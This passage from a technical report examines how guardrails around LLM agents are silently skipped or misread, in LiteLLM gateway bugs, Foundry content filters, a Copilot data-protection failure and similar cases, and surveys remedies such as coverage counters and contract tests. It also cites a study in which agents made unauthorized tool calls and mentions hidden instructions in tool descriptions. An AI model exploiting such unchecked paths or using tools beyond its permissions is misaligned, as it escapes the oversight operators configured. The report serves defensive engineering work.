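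Anai-Guo revised the fix the same day so that each edited piece of text goes back where it came from. A second automated reviewer, Veria, then found another mismatch. LiteLLM has a setting that excludes tool messages from guardrails, which a developer might use to avoid false alarms on database records. The setting matches messages with the role `tool`, which Anthropic's format doesn't have, so the guardrail would now scan tool results that the developer had chosen to exclude.

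The proposal was still open on 4 June 2026, with the second reviewer's objection unresolved. It had no new automated tests when it was first reviewed. To support another format, an adapter has to find the text, return edits to the right field, and apply every existing setting to the new structure. The application keeps running normally if there is a mistake in either of the last two steps.

### One message out of many

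An older integration between the LiteLLM gateway and LLM Guard, a toolkit for scanning prompts and answers, checked only the last message of each request. According to a comment in the code, this was because Llama Guard "has a 4k token limit", which is roughly 3,000 English words. But Llama Guard is a different product, a classifier from another company, and LiteLLM had a separate integration for it. The developer probably copied the line and its comment from that integration.

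The integration therefore had the weakness that TrueFoundry warns about in agent loops, where one request can add several tool results. The code also required the message to be a plain string, so if an application sent the same text as a list of parts, the check did not run and the code raised no error.

LiteLLM's commit *fix(llm_guard.py): add streaming hook for moderation calls* removed this check and added one for streamed answers, but no new check on input. The commit does not explain the removal, so it is unclear whether the maintainers considered the old check inadequate or unnecessary.

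A later LiteLLM change handles the length problem better. According to the change list for 1.93.0, the gateway now sends CrowdStrike's guardrail only the messages that have arrived since the model's last reply, including every result when an agent calls several tools at once. The guardrail therefore does not have to recheck the whole conversation at every step. This assumes that something inspected the earlier messages when they were new. If the guardrail was down for one request, or the application began with an imported conversation, those messages may never be checked.

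### A guardrail that ran only on streamed answers

LiteLLM lets developers attach a guardrail to a model so that it applies to everyone who uses that model. For a time, these guardrails checked streamed answers but not non-streamed ones. Several products document the opposite limit, with streaming weakening the check.

*fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call* (michelligabriele, 2026) traces the failure to a missing step in the LiteLLM gateway. Before running a guardrail, LiteLLM looks for its name in a list attached to the request. If the developer has set the guardrail on the model, LiteLLM first has to copy the name from the model's settings to that list. The code for streamed answers did this, but the code for non-streamed answers did not, so LiteLLM skipped the guardrail. A guardrail named in the request itself still ran.

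The contributor fixed the problem by adding five lines and wrote ten tests for the fix. The maintainers merged the change on 18 March 2026. It was the second attempt to resolve the same bug report, because the first had covered only checks that run before the model call. LiteLLM handled input, streamed answers and ordinary answers in separate code, so developers had to add the same step in each place, and a test of one place could not reveal that the step was missing from another.

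Guardrails of this kind later had the opposite problem. According to LiteLLM's *v1.88.3*, their input check had begun to run more than once per request, which the maintainers also fixed. Running a check twice is much less dangerous than not running it, but it adds delay and may double what the vendor charges.

Strictly speaking, the March fault was a bug inside one component, because the gateway did not work as configured. But the faulty code was there only to connect a model's settings to a third-party guardrail, and the guardrail itself worked. The guardrail's vendor could not have found out by testing its own product that customers were getting half the coverage they had configured.

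### Verdicts that other software misread

In some cases the guardrail inspected the right content and reached a verdict, but the surrounding software misreported it. Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions below 1.87.0 answer a blocked request with status code 500 (normally a server failure) instead of 400 (a problem with the request). LiteLLM corrected the same mistake for the AIM guardrail in version 1.90.0. The content is still blocked, but many programs retry automatically after a 500, and an operator who sees a series of them will look for an outage.

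*ADR-086* (2026), a record of a design decision at Netresearch, describes this problem, which the company found in its own extension for connecting the TYPO3 content management system to language models. The extension runs its guardrails in a pipeline, and they stop a run by raising a special kind of error. The page where developers try out tools recognized errors about budgets and about tools awaiting approval, but not errors from guardrails. It therefore displayed a blocked answer as a server failure and recorded the run as a crash.

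The page now returns status code 200 with a field marking the request as unsuccessful, the name of the guardrail and its reason. This is much clearer to people who use the page, but a program that reads only the status code could now treat a blocked answer as a successful one. The repair is also incomplete for answers that need a person's approval, because the extension reports that approval is required but does not keep the answer in a form it can release once someone approves.

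The same record describes a more serious gap. The extension's pipeline cannot handle answers that are produced piece by piece, so the guardrails never ran on streamed output. Netresearch decided to check each streamed answer after it is complete and log any violation. By then the user has received the text, and the developers call this an audit, not enforcement. The check covers only the first 50,000 bytes, or about 8,000 words of English. The developers argue that a model that repeats a secret usually does so close to where it received it. They offer no evidence for that, but few answers are long enough for the limit to matter. They have left blocking during streaming for later.

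A guardrail's result can also expose internal data. The LiteLLM gateway records the results of custom guardrails in logs and in traces that other monitoring products read. According to LiteLLM's incident report, some custom guardrails could return the entire request instead of a short result, and the gateway then copied internal data, such as request headers, into those records. This mistake is easy to make, and LiteLLM's own LLM Guard integration also returned the request. The gateway's developers had assumed that guardrails would return only a short result. They have since fixed the logging code, and version 1.93.0 also masks credentials in guardrail results before storing them.

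Finally, software meant to confirm coverage can be wrong. The list for 1.93.0 includes a fix for a false "COMPLIANT" result with guardrails that run in more than one mode. The entry is only a title, so the bug's consequences are unclear, but anyone who relied on that result to check whether a guardrail was active could have been misled.

### Two user reports without a confirmed cause

In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why the same input passes Guardrails in Agent Builder but fails*, a team reports that an input passed a guardrail in Agent Builder but failed the same guardrail in ChatKit, although the workflow and guardrail settings were identical. Agent Builder is OpenAI's visual tool for designing and testing agents, and ChatKit is its tool for putting the finished agent into an application's chat window.

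The team suspects that ChatKit adds text before the guardrail runs, so that the guardrail checks a full prompt instead of only the user's words. That would be a good example of a composition failure. The experiments by She and colleagues with retrieved documents make this explanation plausible, but nobody from OpenAI has confirmed it in the thread. The team does not give the input, name the guardrail or say how many times it repeated the test. Some guardrails use a language model whose result on a borderline input can vary between runs, which could explain the observation without any difference between the products. It is also unknown which result was correct, and if the input was harmless, the harm was an unnecessary refusal.

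The second report concerns the older version of Microsoft's Foundry platform. In December 2025, *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working* (Klymok, 2025) described an agent that used a GPT-4.1 model with a content filter attached. The filter was set to block harmful input and output at medium severity. Klymok tried to trigger every category, in Foundry's test page and through the API, and the agent answered normally each time.

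A moderator on Microsoft's support site, whose profile identifies her as external staff, replied that the filter worked in the "Try it out" interface but might not apply consistently when an agent called the model. She added that other users had reported similar problems and that Microsoft was checking with the product team. Klymok accepted the answer, but it is weak evidence of a cause because the moderator hedged and the thread does not include the product team's findings. Klymok's question does not mention a successful direct test, so the claim that the filter worked in "Try it out" rests on her reply alone. Without the test messages, readers cannot tell whether they were severe enough for a medium filter to block.

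If the moderator is right, Klymok wrongly but understandably assumed that a filter attached to a model applies to everything that uses the model. The moderator suggested moving to the newer version of Foundry or calling Microsoft's content safety service separately. Moving requires care because, in the newer version, an agent's own guardrail replaces its model's. A separate call doesn't depend on which guardrail applies, but the developer's code must act on the result.

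### Confidential e-mails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The Copilot case from early 2026 is the only one here in which a skipped check is known to have affected customers' data. Microsoft 365 lets an organization label e-mails as confidential and set data loss prevention policies, which restrict what software may do with sensitive material. Customers used the two together to keep labeled e-mails away from Copilot Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reported that the assistant still read and summarized labeled e-mails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft confirmed this in administrator notice CW1226324, which dates the discovery to 21 January 2026.

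The labels and policies were in place. Microsoft attributed the failure to "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in those two folders, according to TechInformed. Whether the policy protected an e-mail therefore depended on where it was stored. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that inboxes were unaffected, so an administrator who tested the policy with a labeled message in the inbox would have seen it work. TechRadar adds that a sent message may contain the whole thread, including e-mails the user received.

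All the parts came from one company, so using a single vendor does not guarantee that parts will fit together. It is uncertain whether this was a composition failure in the strict sense, because "a code issue" could mean either that the search and policy components were built on different assumptions about folders or that one of them contained a programming error.

The extent of the harm is uncertain too. The e-mails were in the users' own folders, so Copilot presumably summarized them mostly for people who could already open them. That still broke the customers' rules, which were meant to keep the AI system from processing the text at all. Microsoft has deployed a fix. TechInformed found no public information on how many organizations or e-mails were affected, or on when the fault began.

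### How people noticed

In most of these cases, the record gives at least some indication of how the problem came to light and what happened next.

| Case | How it came to light | State of the repair | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM: empty payload | Not stated | Released in 1.90.4 and 1.91.3 | None |
| LiteLLM: Anthropic tool results | A bug report | Proposed, not merged by 4 June 2026 | None |
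| LiteLLM: last message only | A comment in the code | Check removed | None |
| LiteLLM: guardrails set on a model | A bug report | Merged on 18 March 2026 | None |
| Agent Builder and ChatKit | A team compared two products | None confirmed | Possibly a needless refusal |
| Foundry agent | A user tried to trigger the filter | Workarounds only | None |
| TYPO3: streamed answers | The developers' own review | Violations logged, not blocked | None |
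| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Not stated | Fix deployed | Copilot summarized confidential e-mails |

None of the reports mentions an alert from the guardrail. Klymok found the Foundry problem by sending content that the filter should have stopped, and the same method worked for Wu.

A guardrail test has to check whether the guardrail acted, not only how the model answered. LiteLLM 1.93.0 corrected a test of guardrails on live voice and text connections. The old version checked for the wording of a refusal from the model. Many models refuse harmful requests on their own, so the test could have passed with no guardrail running. The new version checks the traffic to the model's provider to see whether the guardrail blocked the request.

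The same change list contains at least nine fixes related to guardrails. Only two, for Responses requests and for Model Armor, clearly concern content that a guardrail had not been checking. Several others concern logs or error handling. This many fixes in one release could mean that the integrations are fragile, or that they are widely used and diligently maintained.

The reports of no harm are also hard to interpret. A harmful tool result that passed through LiteLLM during the gap would have looked like any other request in the guardrail's log. Microsoft could name the affected folders because its e-mails carried labels independent of Copilot, but most text that passes through an agent has no such label.

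## Ways to find and prevent skipped checks

Vendors and researchers have published four main kinds of remedy: counters that show how much a guardrail reads, a shared layer that translates message formats, checks at the point where a tool acts, and tests of the assembled system. The last two have some measured results, although most of the results for tests come from ordinary web services without guardrails. Support for counters and translation layers comes from reasoning about their design.

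### Counting what a guardrail reads

When a developer turns on tracing in Amazon Bedrock's Converse API, the trace shows how many characters of text the guardrail assessed and the total number of characters. In AWS's heavy metal example, where the developer marked only part of the message with `guardContent`, the guardrail assessed 39 of 72 characters, or about 54%.

There can be a serious gap even when the percentage is high. Suppose a retrieval library marks 4,000 characters of documents with `guardContent` and leaves the user's 100-character question unmarked. The counter would show 4,000 of 4,100 characters, or about 98%, although the guardrail skipped everything the user typed.

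The counter's total may also omit tool content that the guardrail never evaluates. AWS doesn't say whether it does. Suppose an agent sends a 39-character question, which the guardrail checks, and a 961-character tool result, which it doesn't. If the total includes the tool result, the counter shows 39 of 1,000 characters, and the gap is obvious. If not, it shows 39 of 39, which looks like full coverage.

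The trace also contains sensitive data, including any values the guardrail masked in the answer, so AWS advises against logging it alongside ordinary responses. To monitor coverage over time, a developer would have to extract the two numbers and discard the rest.

agentgateway's *About guardrails* describes a simpler counter, which records how many checks ran on requests and responses and what each one decided. It would help an operator notice that a guardrail had stopped running, but a check that reads half of a message counts the same as one that reads all of it. In one documented case, even a match leaves no record. If a guardrail set to mask content finds something in a streamed answer, the gateway can't rewrite the text, so it passes the text through and records nothing.

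NeMo Guardrails on Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform can produce more detailed traces that include a separate entry for each rail that ran. Red Hat recommends leaving message content out of these traces in production to protect privacy. Without that content, an operator can use the traces to confirm that a rail ran, but not to see what text it checked.

### One translation layer for many formats

LiteLLM converts the message formats it accepts into a common form, so that each guardrail doesn't have to support all of them. LiteLLM's *Adding Guardrail Support to Endpoints* explains how to write the code for this, called a handler, for each format:

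1. The handler collects the text of a request in a list and records where each piece came from.
2. It sends the whole list to the guardrail in one call.
3. It puts the guardrail's version of each piece back where the original was.

With 3 formats and 8 guardrails, separate integrations would have to cover 24 combinations. A shared layer needs 3 format handlers and 8 guardrail connections, or 11 pieces of code, and supporting a fourth format takes one more handler. Repairs and faults in shared code both affect every guardrail that uses it. In mid-2026, eight guardrails missed the text of Responses requests because they relied on the same helper code.

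LiteLLM's template for new handlers can let such a fault go unnoticed because it calls the guardrail only if the handler has found some text. This avoids pointless calls, but if the handler looks in the wrong field, the request continues unchecked without a warning. When a message consists of several parts, the sample code reads only the `text` field of each part. The code that Anai-Guo proposed to fix, which missed Anthropic's tool results, did the same. LiteLLM tells contributors to pass on whatever kinds of content their format has, but someone who copies the template without adapting it could repeat the mistake.

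LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API*, which is in beta, lets a guardrail vendor connect without adding code to LiteLLM. The vendor runs a service that receives content in a fixed form and returns one of three answers: block, continue unchanged, or continue with edits. LiteLLM says the interface works with all its endpoints, including image generation and audio transcription, but some information is available only for three chat formats (Chat Completions, Responses and Anthropic's Messages).

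| What the guardrail can receive | When checking requests | When checking responses | Formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | Yes | All supported formats |
| Tool definitions | Yes | No | The three chat formats |
| Tool calls | Yes | Yes | The three chat formats |
| The full conversation with roles | Yes | No | The three chat formats |

This interface exposes some failures that would otherwise be silent. If a guardrail edits a Responses request but returns a list that doesn't match the pieces LiteLLM sent, LiteLLM rejects the request with an error that names the guardrail. LiteLLM also blocks requests by default when the guardrail is unreachable or returns an error, unlike the products that fail open. Developers can change this default, but LiteLLM then logs every bypass as critical.

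A guardrail that rewrites whole messages must return all of them, including those it didn't change. If it returns only the edited message, LiteLLM replaces the entire conversation with that message.

These design choices are sensible, but no one seems to have published a comparison of how many gaps developers find with and without a shared layer.

### Checking where the tool acts

A gateway between agents and their tools can inspect a call just before it takes effect. Red Hat does this by connecting NeMo Guardrails to its MCP Gateway, which carries tool calls from agents to tool servers over the Model Context Protocol. Plugins in the gateway send the calls and results to NeMo for checking. An administrator writes the rails once, and they apply to every agent that uses the gateway.

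This arrangement also has to convert the tool servers' results from a stream of events to JSON, which NeMo needs. Once Red Hat's software has found both the gateway and the plugins, it installs a filter that does this conversion. Status fields show whether the software found each of them, but not whether a rail has read any particular result. The feature is a preview, and Red Hat doesn't recommend it for production.

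In agentgateway, a setting called `scope` determines what a guardrail reads.

| Value | Content | Read by default in requests | Read by default in responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SystemPrompt` | The developer's instructions | Yes | No |
| `Messages` | Ordinary text from the user and the model | Yes | Yes |
| `ToolOutput` | Tool results | Yes | No |
| `ToolInput` | Tool-call arguments | No | No |

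Any value a developer sets replaces the default. A developer who wants to add arguments to a request check and sets only `ToolInput` therefore turns off the checks on the other three kinds of content. The documentation warns about this and gives an example that lists all four values.

To stop a tool call before it runs, a developer has to check its arguments in the model's response, where the model proposes the call. By the time the same arguments appear in a request, as part of the conversation history, the tool has usually run. By default, agentgateway doesn't check streamed responses, and when a developer turns those checks on, they cover only ordinary text. A streamed tool call can therefore reach the runtime with its arguments unchecked. agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails* describes separate checks that inspect arguments and results in the traffic between agents and tool servers.

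OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. For authorized cybersecurity work, it recommends comparing the target, action, arguments, caller's identity and time with the approved scope before each sensitive call. OpenAI also warns that applications built with its Agents SDK don't automatically get the review feature in Codex, its coding agent, so a developer who moves a workflow from Codex to the SDK has to add a review.

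#### Traffic that a gateway doesn't check

A gateway can check only the actions that pass through it. An agent may bypass it by running a shell command or editing a file with a tool built into its runtime, starting a program on its own machine, or connecting directly to a tool server.

Other traffic passes through a gateway unchecked. For example, agentgateway doesn't run guardrails on passthrough routes or on requests for embeddings (numerical representations of text used in search). API7's *Guardrails*, which documents the company's AISIX gateway, says the gateway's checks on tool traffic cover tool calls but not the list of available tools, so they would miss a hidden instruction in a tool's description, one of the faults Chen, Huang and colleagues tested. AISIX can block a tool's result, but only after the tool has run.

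#### What researchers have measured

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites the clearest numbers, from a study of a proxy that removes unauthorized tools from the list an agent receives. When only the prompt restricted the agents, the rate of unauthorized calls was between 48.5% and 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt lowered it to between 4% and 37%, and the proxy lowered it to zero. This is good evidence that instructions in a prompt don't replace enforcement. However, the zero follows largely from the proxy's design, and it doesn't cover harmful uses of permitted tools or tools that an agent can reach without the proxy.

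*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examines the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks and finds that fixed rules could enforce 74% of them, often with simple checks on a tool's inputs. This figure is a share of written requirements, not of attacks stopped, and is based partly on the researchers' own judgment.

In a simulated society of agents, *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) found that guardrails at the point of interaction gave the strongest guarantees and that deterrence couldn't replace them. But some harms depend on how someone interprets a permitted action, and the paper leaves these to model alignment and monitoring. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey covering 38 studies, adds that blocking unsafe actions doesn't guarantee that a task will end safely. For instance, if an agent cancels an order and a guardrail then blocks the refund, the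 customer has neither the goods nor the money.

### Testing the assembled system

#### Contract tests

A contract test checks each side of an interface separately. In the "consumer-driven" version, the developers of the part that relies on the interface (the consumer) write tests that record their expectations in a file. The developers of the part that supplies the interface (the provider) then run their software against that file, and a test fails if the software doesn't meet an expectation. Neither team needs to run the other's software.

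In the Paris agent, the guardrail's file would specify that tool results arrive in messages with the role `tool`. The gateway puts them in `user` messages, so the test would fail before the builder deployed the agent.

In *Ensuring Syntactic Interoperability Using Consumer-Driven Contract Testing*, Schwarz, Quast and Riehle (2025) measured how well contract testing works in an open-source data service made of several microservices (small programs that communicate over a network). They wrote contract tests and then planted 53 defects, such as missing or renamed fields.

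| Type of defect | Planted | Caught by the tests as written | Detectable with additional tests | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes on the consumer's side | 19 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Changes on the provider's side | 23 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Changes to web addresses, headers and similar | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 53 | 36 | 5 | 12 |

The contract tests as written caught 36 of the study's 53 defects, or 68%. The study's summary figure of 41, or 77%, includes five defects that only additional tests would have caught. Of the other 12 defects, 11 involved a change in the range of values that a field or parameter can have, which the tests missed because they try only a few sample values.

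If a guardrail's makers add a "review" verdict, a contract test that covers only "allow" and "block" will still pass, even if the runtime ignores the new verdict.

While writing the tests, the team also found four existing mismatches, two about value ranges and two about whether a field was optional. Writing down expectations can therefore reveal mismatches even before anyone runs the tests. However, the results come from a single project, and one of the researchers was among its core developers.

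Contract tests also require cooperation. Schwarz and colleagues point out that developers can't use them with an outside system they don't control, which is common when combining products from several vendors. Even within companies, contract tests are far from universal. *No Free Lunch* (2021) examined 51 industrial microservice systems and found that 13 used consumer-driven contract tests, while 41 used integration tests and 35 used end-to-end tests.

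#### Tests based on a faulty description

Some tools generate tests from a written description of an interface. In *Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness*, Mazhar, Wang and Mäntylä (2026) examined what happens when that description is wrong. They put errors into the descriptions of two benchmark systems without changing the systems themselves, then ran three of these tools.

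Loosening the rules for requests, for instance by making a required field optional, did not change how much of the code or the description the tests covered, but it considerably reduced the quality of the requests and responses. As with Bedrock's counter, a coverage figure can look good even when the checking is poor. Such errors are also common. Mazhar and colleagues cite a study of 91 published descriptions in which 40% produced errors when a correct program called the real service, although the services caused some of those errors.

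*Systematic API Testing Through Model Checking and Executable Contracts* (2026) had better results with contracts that a computer can run. The tests generated from them caught all three faults in a small tournament management system. Three faults are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the method can take a lot of computation. The number of call sequences grew from 7 for the smallest model of that system to about 312,000 for the largest.

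#### Integration tests

An integration test runs two or more real parts together. *Benchmarking Component and Integration Testing in Microservices* (Gregor, Skalski and Pretschner) compared integration tests with component tests, which examine one service and simulate the others. Four student teams wrote tests for a train-booking system often used in research, and the researchers merged the teams' tests into 1,365 component tests and 210 integration tests.

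The tests revealed 51 faults. Only component tests found 36 of them, only integration tests found 10, and both found the other 5. Testing each service separately would have missed about a fifth of the known faults. Nobody knows how many faults both kinds of test missed, so the study doesn't show what share of all faults such tests catch.

Of the 51 faults, 29 showed up only in tests with valid but unusual inputs or settings. A guardrail test that sends one ordinary chat message could similarly miss a problem that appears only when the guardrail receives a list of tool results.

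#### A harmless marker on every path

A more direct test for a skipped check is to send harmless but recognizable text through the system and confirm that the guardrail reacts. In the NeMo examples in Red Hat's documentation, the rails should block messages such as "My name is John Smith" and a dummy social security number, but allow a question about the capital of France. The response to each message lists the rails that ran.

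Red Hat sends these examples directly to NeMo's checking service as user messages. This confirms that the rails work, but not that an agent's tool results ever reach them. The sample configuration also has rails only for user messages.

LiteLLM's template for handler tests checks the connection between components more directly. It replaces the guardrail with a mock that adds the word "GUARDRAILED" to every piece of text it receives, then checks whether the word appears in the right place in the request. If it does, the handler found the text and put the edited version back correctly.

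A test like this on an Anthropic tool result would have exposed both the missed text and the misplaced edit in the case Anai-Guo reported. But the template's input test uses only a plain "Hello" message, so a handler that ignores tool results would pass.

Covering every path takes many more tests. Three message formats, each with and without streaming, and four kinds of content (system prompts, user text, tool arguments and tool results) make 24 combinations. The evidence for this method comes from individual cases such as those of Klymok and Wu, and no study seems to have measured what share of skipped checks it finds.

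#### Tests with the guardrail switched off

Because a model may refuse a harmful prompt on its own, a developer can repeat the test without the guardrail. If the result is the same both times, the test provides no evidence that the guardrail did anything.

NVIDIA's "BOMB ME" demonstration uses this kind of comparison. Ray's paired runs with and without a gate measured the effect of that gate in one experiment, but they don't show how reliably such comparisons reveal skipped checks.

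In live systems, agentgateway's audit mode runs a guardrail and records what it finds, but lets the content continue unchanged. The documentation recommends starting a new guardrail in this mode, reviewing what it flags in real traffic and then turning on enforcement. Developers can use audit mode to check that a guardrail is reading the right content, but they still have to test separately whether the system acts on the guardrail's verdict.
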